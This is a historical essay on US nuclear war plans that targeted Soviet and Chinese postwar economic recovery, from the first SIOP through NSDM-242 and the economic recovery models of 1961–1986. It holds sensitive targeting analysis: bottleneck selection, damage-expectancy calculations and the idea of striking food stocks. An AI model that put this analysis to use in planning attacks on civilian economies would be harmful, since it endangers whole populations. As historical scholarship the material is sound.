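# Targeting an adversary's postwar recovery in nuclear war plans

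## Industry as a target before 1974

Recovery targeting is the practice of aiming nuclear weapons at what an enemy would need to rebuild its economy and power after a war. A country that can rebuild fast loses less from a nuclear strike, so its enemy has a reason to aim at the means of rebuilding. It is harder to say whether such an attack would work and so cancel the advantage of a quick recovery. The United States made recovery targeting official policy in 1974. By then, American planners had been aiming at Soviet industry for a quarter of a century, but for other reasons and with a different measure of success.

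### Terms and the chain of guidance

Strategists distinguish counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's military forces and above all its nuclear forces, from countervalue attacks, which target what an enemy society values, chiefly its cities and industry. Damage limitation is any measure that reduces the harm a country suffers in a nuclear war, whether by destroying the enemy's weapons, defending against them or protecting people and industry. A country might also limit damage by being able to rebuild quickly, since a loss that lasts three years does less harm than one that lasts thirty. This approach, called recovery-based damage limitation, depends on recovery assets, which are the plants, power supply, transport, skilled people and administration needed for rebuilding.

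Industry is hard to classify in this scheme. A tank factory is war-supporting industry, meaning that it supplies forces during a war. A cement works is useful mainly for rebuilding cities afterward. Steel mills, refineries and power stations serve both purposes, so destroying an enemy's war-supporting industry will also set back its recovery to some degree, even if planners don't intend it.

From 1961 to 2003 the American plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. In principle, the plan derived from a presidential directive on the purposes for which the country would use nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense turned the directive into a nuclear weapons employment policy, or NUWEP, with instructions for war planners. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, added military guidance. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, at Strategic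 Air Command headquarters in Nebraska, then chose the targets and assigned weapons to them.

Before 1974 the upper half of this chain barely existed. There was no NUWEP, and the Joint Chiefs' National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy served in its place. The staff of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told him in *HAK Talking Points, DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing* (1972) that this policy had changed little since the early 1960s. A year later the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* identified only one formal presidential directive on nuclear policy, apart from those on arms talks, and that directive dealt with which forces to buy.

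Civilians did not check how the planners in Nebraska carried out their instructions either. Much of what the public knows about the plans comes from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that seeks the release of secret records. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, by the Archive's analyst William Burr (2020), dates the first real civilian influence on the planning staff to the mid-1980s. A president's stated aims are therefore weak evidence of where the weapons were aimed, and the planning documents are better evidence.

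### Ball bearings and oil

The idea of stopping an economy by hitting the right part of it predates nuclear weapons. In the Second World War, American air planners looked for a bottleneck in German industry, a product or plant so hard to replace that its loss would halt much other production. Ball bearings seemed to be one, because almost every engine and vehicle needed them and about half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt.

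The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), drawing on the industry's records, found that a raid in August 1943 had cut bearing production at Schweinfurt to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. A second raid in October again did heavy damage, but the Americans lost so many bombers that they did not attack the town again for four months. The Germans used the time to disperse the plants, draw on their stocks and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing. Recovery was easier because the bombs had damaged the machine tools less than the buildings. Output had recovered by the autumn of 1944, and the survey found no measurable loss of essential war production.

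The attack on oil in 1944 came much closer to what the planners wanted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* reports that synthetic fuel production fell from a peak of 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Oil was a truer bottleneck than bearings because an air force burns fuel every day and has no substitute for it. But the bombers also kept going back, hitting the largest plant, Leuna, 22 times. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that after the first raid, several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days.

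An industry's output the day after a raid was a poor guide to its output a year later. Much depended on how fast the Germans could make repairs and whether the bombers could return to undo them.

In 1949 a panel under Lieutenant General H.R. Harmon reviewed TROJAN, one of the first atomic war plans, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities. According to Burr, the panel concluded that even a perfect attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent, and that the United States would have to attack again to prevent recovery. The panel did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still seize parts of Western Europe.

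### The first integrated plan

By 1961 the United States had far more weapons, and many of them were hydrogen bombs. The first SIOP, SIOP-62, took effect that April. President Kennedy heard a briefing on it in September, which survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

The choice of targets came from a study that had compared retaliation against military targets alone, cities and industry alone, and an "optimum mix" of the two. The study found fault with the first two options, and President Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960. Planners then cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. Many of these were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. About 800 of the aim points were military. With time to ready its whole force, the United States would have sent 3,267 weapons.

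Industry and cities made up a minority of the aim points, but the plan reached almost every Soviet city of 50,000 people or more. Burr cites Joint Chiefs estimates that the full force would have struck 295 cities and killed about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people. According to the National Security Archive, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945, would have received three 80-kiloton weapons.

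The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that they had designed the plan for execution as a whole. They saw little point in sparing the cities, because fallout would still kill many millions, as would strikes on military targets near cities, and the Soviets might well be unable to tell a limited attack from a total one. The plan also covered only the initial attack. It made no provision for returning months later to destroy what the enemy had repaired, as the bombers had done to keep Leuna out of action.

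### Three tasks and a figure of 70 percent

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, wanted a president to have more choice. In October 1961 the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance, and the planners used it to write SIOP-63, which went into force in August 1962 and shaped its successors until the mid-1970s. The guidance divided the work into three tasks, which planners came to call ALPHA, BRAVO and CHARLIE. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, gives their contents as they stood under Nixon:

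- ALPHA was the destruction of Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, together with the highest political and military command posts.
- BRAVO was the destruction of other military targets outside cities, such as barracks and tactical airfields.
- CHARLIE was the destruction of nuclear forces inside cities and of 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector.

According to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the third task originally required planners to choose the critical parts of industry, technology and government whose loss would most reduce the Soviet and Chinese ability to keep fighting. This aim fit poorly with the short war that the Air Force expected. In a speech cited by Burr, General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command for much of the 1950s, said he could not foresee a protracted war. In a war lasting hours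 or days, little of a factory's output would reach the front even if the factory survived. Any good reason for aiming so many weapons at industry therefore had to involve deterring a war or shaping the balance of power after one.

The 70 percent figure originated in an instruction from the Joint Chiefs, who told planners to set aside enough forces for the third task to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. According to the Strategic Air Command's historians, floor space was used only to set the size of this force, not to define what planners should aim at. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) instead treats the figure as a level of destruction that commanders had to reach. The Air Force historians wrote within about two years of the events and are explicit on the point, so their reading is probably the better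 one for 1961, though the distinction had disappeared a few years later.

The method of picking targets, as the Strategic Air Command describes it, did not account for recovery. No step dealt with how long a factory would take to replace. Planners began with an inventory of some 12,000 installations, kept those of strategic significance, and gave each a value within its task. A computer grouped neighboring installations into "target islands", and the planners then looked for the smallest number of aim points that would do the required damage. A factory's importance as a target therefore depended on its assigned value and on what stood near it.

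### A "viable" society

In June 1964 the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the guidance for the next plan, SIOP-64. The National Security Archive made the review public in *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). The review contains the plainest surviving statement of why the United States would attack industry. The largest retaliatory option combined all three tasks, and its purpose was to "remove the enemy from the category of a major industrial power" and to leave a postwar balance that favored the United States. The Joint Staff held that meeting the existing goals, which included destroying 70 percent of industrial floor space, would end the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

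McNamara had used the same word in September 1963, when he asked for an estimate of the forces that could destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as a loss of 30 percent of the population and 50 percent of industrial capability. This standard became known as assured destruction. It was never an option in the SIOP, but Burr shows that McNamara used it to decide how many missiles to buy.

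The Joint Staff's treatment of China shows how flexible the standard was. Killing 30 percent of all Chinese, some 212 million people, would have taken an "exorbitant" effort because 84 percent of them lived in the countryside. After the 30 largest cities, each further weapon achieved much less. The staff therefore proposed lower requirements: 30 cities instead of 50, the deaths of 30 percent of city dwellers, and half of industrial floor space instead of 70 percent. It concluded that China would then no longer be a viable nation. The staff appears to have based the new threshold on where additional weapons became less effective, rather than on what the Chinese economy needed to survive.

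The review also raised the possibility of judging success mainly by the number of deaths and only secondarily by industrial damage. Time's *What You Should Know About That Top-Secret U.S. Nuclear Hit List* describes a precedent, a 1956 Strategic Air Command study that listed urban centers along with airfields and industry in a way that suggested people were themselves the target. The National Security Archive interprets the 1964 proposal to mean that the condition of the factories might matter less once the workers, clerks and managers were dead. This comes close to treating skilled people as a recovery asset. Historians do not know whether planners ever adopted this measure of success.

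Planners also had to meet a high damage expectancy, meaning the average damage to a target over many repetitions of the same attack. The 1964 guidance set it at 90 percent for most targets, apparently including industry, and at 95 percent for the most urgent nuclear targets. Meeting these requirements took many weapons. If one weapon has a 70 percent chance of arriving and destroying its target, a second independent weapon raises the chance to 91 percent and a third to about 97 percent. A planner who must reach 90 percent therefore has to assign a second weapon to a target that the first would probably destroy. Planners calculated damage from blast alone and left out fire, which would have consumed much of any city under attack.

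### The plan in 1971

Nixon inherited SIOP-4, a revision with the same basic structure. Burr's counts for 1971, given below, are rounded. A preemptive strike is one the United States would have launched on intelligence that a Soviet attack was imminent.

| Attack option | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | ALPHA | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,500 | 2,200 |
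| Preemptive | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,200 | 2,100 |

A president could also order a withhold, a set of targets excluded from the attack, such as a whole country or the command posts in Moscow and Beijing. Neither of the preemptive options included cities and industry in 1964, but one of them did by 1971.

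Adding CHARLIE to a preemptive strike took 700 more weapons and brought 4,300 more installations under attack, or about six for each added weapon. ALPHA by itself needed nearly two weapons for each installation. Much of the difference comes from collocation, which means that several targets, or targets and people, are so close together that one weapon hits them all. Missile silos stand apart and resist blast, whereas steel works, rail yards and munitions plants are crowded together in cities, among the inhabitants. Some of the extra installations were nuclear sites inside cities, so the ratio is not purely industrial, but industry still took relatively few weapons to destroy.

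American forces could also be confident of destroying industry. A committee under Kissinger studied the nuclear war plan in 1971 and concluded that the United States could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could do little to limit damage to itself. Burr reports that the United States could still damage 70 percent of the war-supporting economic targets in the Soviet Union and China.

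Industry's rank among the planners' priorities is less certain. *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, written in July 1972 by a Pentagon panel under John S. Foster, the department's head of research, described an existing policy that assigned weapons first to cities and industry and second to nuclear forces. The *HAK Talking Points, DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing*, written by Kissinger's staff the same month, gave the reverse order. According to the National Security Archive, CHARLIE, the task covering cities and industry, took only 11 percent of strategic forces in 1969, which is some evidence for the staff's version. But the 1964 guidance had provided for a secure force to strike cities and industry under all conditions, and planners could have reserved those weapons first and still given most of the rest to military targets.

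### What the criterion measured

On either account, the goal was to destroy a given amount of industry on the day of the attack, regardless of how long rebuilding would take. Two countries could each lose 70 percent of their industrial floor space, and one might recover in a third of the time because its power stations, spare parts or engineers had survived. A planner could meet the goal by destroying whatever floor space was easiest to hit, while leaving intact the few plants that the others depended on. Floor space was a doubtful measure even of immediate loss, because the bombing of Schweinfurt had shown that machine tools could survive the destruction of the buildings that housed them, although nuclear blast and fire would have spared much less.

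The aim was to end the war on favorable terms, and no one judged the war as a whole by postwar recovery. The 1973 working group noted in the State Department's record that officials had often measured how favorable the terms were by the number of strategic weapons each side would have left.

Foster's panel proposed a new aim, which was to attack political, industrial and military targets so as to maximize the time the Soviet Union and China would need to recover. In *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, the panel also listed the analysis it still lacked, including an investigation of which targets would have that effect. It expected some of this work to take six months to a year. Nixon approved the new aim eighteen months after the panel proposed it.

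## The 1974 guidance and the goal of prolonging recovery

Foster's proposal to lengthen an enemy's recovery went through an interagency review, a presidential directive and instructions from the Secretary of Defense before it reached the planners in Nebraska with its aim almost intact. During this process, officials argued about whether the aim would deter the Soviet Union and whether it would change the effects of an attack, and they put off deciding how to measure a delay in recovery.

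### From proposal to directive

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense who had set up Foster's panel, sent its proposals to Nixon in December 1972, shortly before leaving office. According to Burr, Kissinger's staff saw "important gaps and major unresolved issues" in them but welcomed the chance to bring nuclear policy under the president's control. In February 1973 Kissinger ordered a wider study, National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169), in which officials from the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency joined those from the Pentagon. Foster, who had proposed the new aim, chaired this group too.

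The group reported in June and endorsed the aim. In August, Kissinger met senior officials to discuss the next step. General Weinel, the director of the Joint Staff, warned that new plans could take up to two years, partly because planners did not know which targets they had to destroy to "do the most damage".

In *Nuclear Policy*, a January 1974 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger recommended that the largest attacks aim at "inhibiting the early return of the Soviet Union to major power status". The Joint Staff had already written in 1964 of removing the enemy from the ranks of the major industrial powers, but the word "early" added time to the goal. Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, or NSDM-242, on January 17. Its better-known half called for limited nuclear options, small strikes meant to end a war before it grew. Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, approved the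 first NUWEP on April 3.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American research institute, credits these documents with establishing a framework for nuclear policy that has lasted to the present. This is truer of the limited options than of recovery targeting, which President Carter dropped as a priority in 1980, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

### The case for aiming at recovery

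By 1973 the Soviet Union had put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines, and the NSSM 169 group concluded, as Kissinger's committee had in 1971, that attacking those missiles would do little to limit damage to the United States. Officials therefore needed another reason for a large retaliatory attack.

Four years later, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent the president *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, which included a Defense Department report that recounts the group's reasoning. Earlier officials had decided how much death and damage the Soviet Union would find unacceptable and had threatened to inflict it. The group thought that threatening to deny Soviet leaders the power and influence they hoped to have after the war would deter them better.

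Targeting recovery appealed to the group partly because the threat was more credible. Killing tens of millions of people after American cities had burned would gain the United States nothing, so an enemy might doubt that a president would order it. Slowing the enemy's recovery might at least keep it from dominating the postwar world. According to the State Department's record, the group valued the fact that the United States would have an interest in carrying out this threat. Members also believed that the new targeting threatened each of the three groups that held power in the Soviet Union and China: the political leadership, the technocrats and the military.

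The group had several reasons for rejecting the alternative of aiming at people:

- The United States would probably lose a contest in deaths. Planners estimated in 1972 that an all-out war begun by the Soviet Union would kill 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens. Americans were more concentrated in cities, and American warheads were smaller.
- Soviet civil defense might save many people, though no one knew how many.
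- Soviet leaders might tolerate more deaths than Americans assumed. The country had lost about 20 million people in the Second World War, and millions more in the collectivization of farms and Stalin's purges.
- Members thought it wrong for American strategy to emphasize the killing of noncombatants.

These arguments were stronger against the old threat than for the new one. Leaders who could accept 20 million deaths might also accept a long reconstruction, and the Soviet Union had already been through one after 1945. The group admitted that no one could be confident about what would deter Moscow or Beijing. Its members agreed only that a threat to recovery would deter a major attack at least as well as other threats, and some doubted that it would do better.

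### Schlesinger's instructions

*Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1974), the surviving text of Schlesinger's NUWEP, set a goal for a war that the United States could not keep limited. The United States would try to maximize its political, economic and military power relative to the enemy's after the war, so that the enemy could not dominate it. Officials had little hope of protecting American cities, so the United States would have to pursue this goal mostly by weakening the Soviet Union and China.

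Schlesinger gave the planners four objectives for major attacks:

1. Destroy selected economic and military resources critical to the enemy's postwar recovery, however the war began. The damage had to cause a "decisive reduction" in the enemy's economic power and "prolong markedly" its recovery.
2. Destroy the enemy's political leadership, its means of control and its military command, as far as necessary or practicable, so that it could not fight effectively or keep political control at home.
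3. Destroy or neutralize, as far as practicable, the nuclear forces that threatened the United States and its allies.
4. Destroy or neutralize, as far as practicable, the enemy's conventional forces, partly to deny it resources from abroad.

Only the first objective mentions recovery, but the second and fourth also served the goal of prolonging it. Rebuilding requires a government that can direct labor and materials. An army can keep order during the work or seize from neighboring countries what its own country lacks. In their contribution to the 1977 report, the Joint Chiefs gave the example of Soviet forces taking over European industry as a basis for recovery.

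The order in which planners assigned weapons to these objectives depended on the state of American forces. Schlesinger described one case in which the forces were at everyday readiness and had suffered a full-scale Soviet attack, and another in which they had had time to prepare and were undamaged. In both cases, planners first had to assign enough weapons to meet one objective, then divide the rest among the other three in decreasing order of emphasis.

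The recovery objective almost certainly came first, because it was the only one that applied under all conditions of war initiation and the only one without a qualification about what was practicable. The exact order of the other three is less certain. In the draft policy that the NSSM 169 group reviewed, Soviet intercontinental missiles ranked higher in an American first strike than in a retaliatory strike, where they ranked last, presumably because many of their silos would by then be empty.

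The targets with first claim on the weapons did not necessarily receive the largest share of them. When American forces were undamaged and fully ready, planners also had to aim at least one warhead at every Soviet intercontinental or medium-range missile site, bomber base and missile-submarine base, even where the strike would do only short-term damage.

### Four criteria and an old number

For the enemy's urban, industrial, political and economic base, Schlesinger set four minimum criteria:

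- Inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 percent of each country's war-supporting economic base.
- Aim at least one weapon at an industrial facility in each of the top 250 urban areas in the Soviet Union and the top 125 in China, ranked by economic worth.
- Aim at least one weapon at each major center of government.
- Neutralize other targets critical to recovery, including military targets, that the first three criteria did not cover.

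None of the criteria specified a length of time. Planners could check the first three by counting facilities, cities and weapons. Only the fourth, which included no number, required them to know what a recovery would depend on.

The second criterion spread the attack widely. The 250th Soviet city would be hit whether or not the country's recovery depended on anything there. In China, the requirement covered more than four times as many urban areas as the 30 cities the Joint Staff had proposed in 1964. American forces had grown since then, so planners could target more cities.

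The 70 percent in the first criterion came from the old policy. In the late 1960s officials had believed they could deter the Soviet Union by threatening to destroy about a third of its population and 70 percent of its war-supporting economic base. In *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977), a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that this base produced less than a third of the value of Soviet industrial output, and that people sometimes mistook 70 percent of the base for 70 percent of all industrial capacity. By simple proportion, 70 percent of the base came to less than a quarter of industrial output. The chiefs wrote that an attack on the base would not cripple the Soviet economy.

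They listed this among the conclusions of the studies that led to NSDM-242, so the officials who wrote the NUWEP probably knew of it. Schlesinger kept the figure and the base anyway. Destroying 70 percent of the base was originally supposed to deter the Soviet Union from starting a war, but under the new policy it was supposed to slow Soviet rebuilding afterward.

The two purposes call for different targets. Plants that mattered for rebuilding but lay outside the war-supporting base would come under the fourth criterion, but only if someone had identified them as critical. The new aim therefore depended heavily on a list of targets that did not yet exist.

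### How much damage, and what to leave out

Schlesinger also changed the rule on how thoroughly to destroy each target. In 1964 planners had to reach a damage expectancy of 90 percent for most targets. Under the 1974 guidance, they were not normally to exceed 90 percent at any one aim point, and they had to account for damage from weapons aimed at nearby points.

If each weapon has a 65 percent chance of arriving and destroying its target, two independent weapons raise the chance to about 88 percent, and three raise it to about 96 percent. The old rule required a planner to assign the third weapon, but under the new one the planner would normally stop at two and could use the third elsewhere. Schlesinger told planners to look for such cases, where another weapon would add little at one target and might do more at a different one.

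This change made sense for an attack on an economy, because a third weapon on one steel works would delay recovery little if a power station serving several factories were still standing. But damage expectancy still did not account for how long a target would take to replace.

The NUWEP distinguished withholds, which fell into six categories, from prohibited targets, which planners had to leave out of an option in advance. The urban category covered targets in or near cities of 100,000 or more people. A target counted as collocated with a city if attacking it would do moderate damage to at least 10 percent of the city's residential floor space. The other five categories covered whole countries, the centers of government in Moscow and Beijing, national military command, the sensors that leaders would use to assess an attack, and flights over the Soviet Union on the way to China.

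There were four major attack options, two for each enemy:

| Option | Enemy | Targets | Available withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies | Nuclear and conventional forces and their command | Urban, country, national government, national military command |
| M2 | Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies | All M1 targets, plus resources in the Soviet Union needed for recovery | Country |
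| M3 | China and its Asian allies | Nuclear and conventional forces and their command | Urban, country, national government, national military command, Soviet overflight |
| M4 | China and its Asian allies | All M3 targets, plus resources in China needed for recovery | Country, Soviet overflight |

Only M2 and M4 included recovery targets, and a president who chose either option lost the urban withhold. Most recovery assets were in cities, so a major attack on recovery that spared the cities would have missed many of its targets. The president also lost the withhold for national government. The United States would want Soviet leaders alive to negotiate in a limited war, but destroying them was one of the four objectives in a general war.

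The NSSM 169 group also wanted the United States to hold back its large attacks on recovery targets during a limited conflict, so that Soviet leaders would still have something to lose. For this to work, the weapons assigned to those targets had to survive a long exchange and remain ready for use.

NSDM-242 also provided, for the first time, for a secure reserve force. Its main purpose was to protect the United States from threats after the war and to let it make threats of its own. The Joint Chiefs later thought the reserve could also accomplish whatever the first attack had not. In principle, the United States could have struck a rebuilt refinery again, as its bombers had returned to Leuna. But Schlesinger did not allow planners to rely on the reserve to meet the four objectives, so they had to plan for the first attack to cause the whole delay in recovery.

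### The list of critical targets

NSDM-242 required the Pentagon to analyze which targets were critical to Soviet and Chinese recovery. A draft of the analysis was ready in January 1975, a year after Nixon signed the directive. The draft's summary survives in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975). Brigadier General Welch directed the work, using material from the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The government has kept the number of targets secret.

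The study group reported that targets varied in importance and that deciding how many to attack involved "considerable judgment." It expected the list to change as Soviet and Chinese industry changed and as intelligence improved. Some individual targets differed from those on the old list, but the group expected the new list to require about as many aim points, which suggests that the new purpose had a modest effect on the size of the attack.

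The group's advice on how many weapons the country needed was equally flexible. The group said that existing forces could meet the objective, as could forces within the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union had recently agreed on at Vladivostok. Planners could usefully add targets if they had more weapons, and could still meet the objective if they had fewer and covered less. These positions were compatible because no one had specified how long the attack had to delay Soviet recovery. A required delay of, say, fifteen years would have meant a minimum number of weapons.

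This flexibility confirmed a warning the NSSM 169 group gave in 1973. The group said officials might use the new policy to argue for more weapons, especially because the policy counted conventional forces as recovery targets. It also noted that no one could rigorously deduce a list of required weapons from such general objectives. The 1975 study group did not use the policy to argue for more weapons. It told the president that the target list was not a minimum requirement for buying forces or negotiating arms limits.

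### People and their workplaces

Earlier plans had targeted the urban labor force to some extent, but the 1975 study group confirmed that the new policy no longer targeted the population as such. Schlesinger had already told planners not to aim at homes, while accepting that attacks on other targets might do substantial damage to homes and people. The study group thought officials could use the change publicly to correct the record and reduce the "moral onus" attached to American nuclear doctrine.

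The group also acknowledged that very many people would still die, because they lived close to the political, economic and military targets. Some members of the NSSM 169 group had doubted from the start that the results of an attack under the new criteria would differ much from those of the retaliation against cities that the United States already threatened. Burr similarly criticizes Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon for contrasting attacks on people with attacks on economic and political structures without explaining how they differed in practice.

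According to the report that Brzezinski forwarded, analysts found that SIOP-5, the first plan written under the new criteria, reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about two percent, leaving civil defense aside. Applied to the 1972 estimate of 82 million deaths, that would be fewer than two million people. The critics were right that excluding population from the list of permitted targets had little effect on how many people would be killed.

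The survival of skilled workers could still have affected recovery, because they would be needed for rebuilding. Under the new policy, an attack would kill them only if they were near something on the target list. The study group expected substantial deaths if the Soviets or Chinese did not evacuate their cities. If they did evacuate, the attack might destroy the factories but leave alive many of the people who knew how to rebuild them.

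Other objections had less to do with recovery. In December 1973 the State Department's planning staff warned Kissinger in a paper that the new policy as a whole might weaken deterrence and encourage too much reliance on nuclear weapons. The staff's main concern was the idea of controlling a limited nuclear war. Kissinger called the paper good but disagreed with much of it.

SIOP-5, a war plan meant to prolong Soviet recovery, went into effect early in 1976. In May 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended keeping the policy but listed several improvements it needed, including a way to compare how the two sides would recover after a war. In the report that went to Carter later that year, they added that they still needed more intelligence before they could forecast recovery.

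## Models of economic recovery and what they could tell planners, 1961–1986

By the time the Joint Chiefs complained that they could not forecast recovery, American analysts had been working on the problem for almost twenty years, though most of them were studying the American economy. Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) report in *Recovery From Nuclear Attack* that the civil defense agency and its predecessor spent more than $17 million on recovery research between 1963 and 1973. Civil defense researchers wanted to know whether the United States would recover from a Soviet attack, while war planners wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would take to recover from an American one. Both groups had to estimate recovery time from a list of destroyed factories, and their methods gave answers ranging from about a decade to no recovery at all.

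### A race against the food supply

In 1961 Sidney Winter, an economist at the RAND Corporation, warned a House subcommittee that an economy might fail to restart production before its stocks ran out. *Nuclear Crash*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), quotes Winter's fear of a "spiral of cumulative disorganization" that would end only at a much lower level of economic life.

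Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, then worked out what an economy would need in order to avoid this. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a review of the research written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the central equation:

L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

L is the number of surviving workers, and K is the surviving capital (plant and equipment). The left side is total output. Each worker produces f(K/L), which rises with capital per worker, though by less and less. The right side is what output has to cover, which is a subsistence amount c for each worker, replacement of the fraction d of capital that wears out, and the government's fixed commitments R, such as defense.

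For a given number of workers, some amount of capital, K*, makes the two sides equal. An economy with less than K* and no stocks cannot both feed its workers and maintain its plant, so it shrinks. Above K*, an economy has something left to invest, so it grows.

In a weak economy, survivors with a food stock S can live on it for S/(cL) periods and put their output into rebuilding. If they have a year's food, they have a year to raise their capital to K*. Winter described this as a race between rebuilding the capital stock and using up the inventories.

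An attacker could therefore aim at grain stores as well as factories. In the model, the value of extra damage also depends on how close the economy is to the threshold. Destroying a few more plants could turn recovery into collapse if the economy were near the threshold, but would only delay recovery somewhat if it were well above it.

Winter was describing the limits of feasible production, not making a forecast. He expected the model to be too optimistic if used as a forecast, because it treats all capital as interchangeable. But the surviving plant might be of the wrong kind or far from the surviving workers.

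In *Economic Recovery*, another RAND paper, Hirshleifer (1965) compared the resources that would survive with the needs of the survivors. He expected a period of privation but thought the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about ultimate recovery. That record was limited evidence, since no country had ever lost half its industry in a day.

### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Most later models divided the economy into industries and used input-output tables, which show how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its own product. An analyst cut each industry's capacity by the amount an attack would destroy, then used a computer to find the largest total output the remaining capacity could produce. The result showed which industries were bottlenecks.

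The tables describe peacetime production, and the usual method treats their proportions as fixed. In 1965 the analysts J. Wright and B. Smith tested how much that assumption mattered. They simulated an attack of 6,920 megatons that left 82 percent of American industrial capacity standing. Hill reports that effective capacity was zero with fixed proportions. When Wright and Smith removed the inputs they thought producers could do without in an emergency, it rose to 78 percent. For a larger attack, which 68 percent of capacity survived, the same change raised effective capacity from zero to 63 percent.

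Suppose an attack destroys 95 percent of the supply of an input that accounts for 2 percent of production costs, but nothing else. If producers need inputs in fixed proportions, output falls to 5 percent of its old level, however cheap the missing input was. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula instead, which lets other inputs substitute for the missing one and weights each input by its share of costs. Under that formula, output falls to 0.05^0.02 ≈ 0.94, or 94 percent of its old level.

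Most real cases lie between these two. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily inputs can replace each other, and is zero for fixed proportions and one for Cobb-Douglas. For values in between, output in this example is (0.02 × 0.05^−r + 0.98)^(−1/r), where r = 1/σ − 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 5% |
| 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
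| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 94% |

The same attack causes a catastrophe if the elasticity of substitution is 0.25 and a severe depression if it is 0.5, and nobody could measure the elasticity of a bombed economy in advance. The elasticity would also change over time. A factory that runs out of a chemical may have to stop that week, but its engineers may find another process within a year. Fixed proportions probably describe the first months better, and Cobb-Douglas the later years. Whether the economy survives until then depends on its stocks, as in Winter's race.

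By 1970 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that worked for the Pentagon, were using formulas of this kind. The formulas allowed labor and machinery to replace each other within an industry, but the analysts still used a fixed table to work out what materials each industry needed.

Even a detailed table of industries' purchases was a poor guide to which materials mattered. A 1977 study of the aluminum industry, quoted by Hill, found that a table of 367 sectors included inputs with "low dollar values but without suitable substitutes." The table omitted some necessary supplies, such as the refractory brick that lines furnaces. A planner looking for Soviet bottlenecks would have needed to know how individual plants worked, which statistics on the value of each industry's purchases could not show.

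In 1968 Edward Pearsall, also at the Institute for Defense Analyses, looked for bottlenecks in the American economy. He designed separate attacks on 52 manufacturing sectors and on ports of entry, and tested whether the survivors of each could regain the 1958 American standard of living. Attacks on ten of the 53 targets could prevent this. The ten included petroleum refining, primary iron and steel, and tobacco. A shortage of cigarettes would be unlikely to stop reconstruction, so a bottleneck in the model was not necessarily one in the real economy.

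Pearsall thought the country could overcome most of these shortages with substitutes, other sources of supply, longer working hours and new investment. He also concluded that light and moderate attacks would cause worse imbalances than heavy ones, because a heavy attack destroys so many cities that it kills customers as well as destroying factories, so demand falls along with supply. This was a problem for recovery targeting as the United States practiced it. Schlesinger's guidance called for at least one weapon on industry in each of 250 Soviet urban areas, and an attack that broad would have reduced the effect of any bottleneck it created.

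Bottlenecks could also be cheap to remove. Bernard Sobin of the Research Analysis Corporation estimated in 1969 that the resources surviving a large attack on American cities could support 151 million people. Shortages in four food-processing industries, such as flour milling, kept the number from being higher. Investing $295 million in those industries would have raised it to 200 million. An attacker who relied on such a bottleneck would have had to prevent that investment.

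### The refinery case

Oil refining was the bottleneck that analysts found most convincing. In 1969, Stephen Allen of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) simulated attacks on four American industries. An attack on refineries with 50 three-megaton weapons destroyed 45 percent of refining capacity but left more than 96 percent of the population and 89 percent of manufacturing. Output still fell further than in his attacks on machinery, chemicals or metals. Allen reasoned that refiners had never found it worthwhile to keep spare capacity, so almost any damage would create a shortage.

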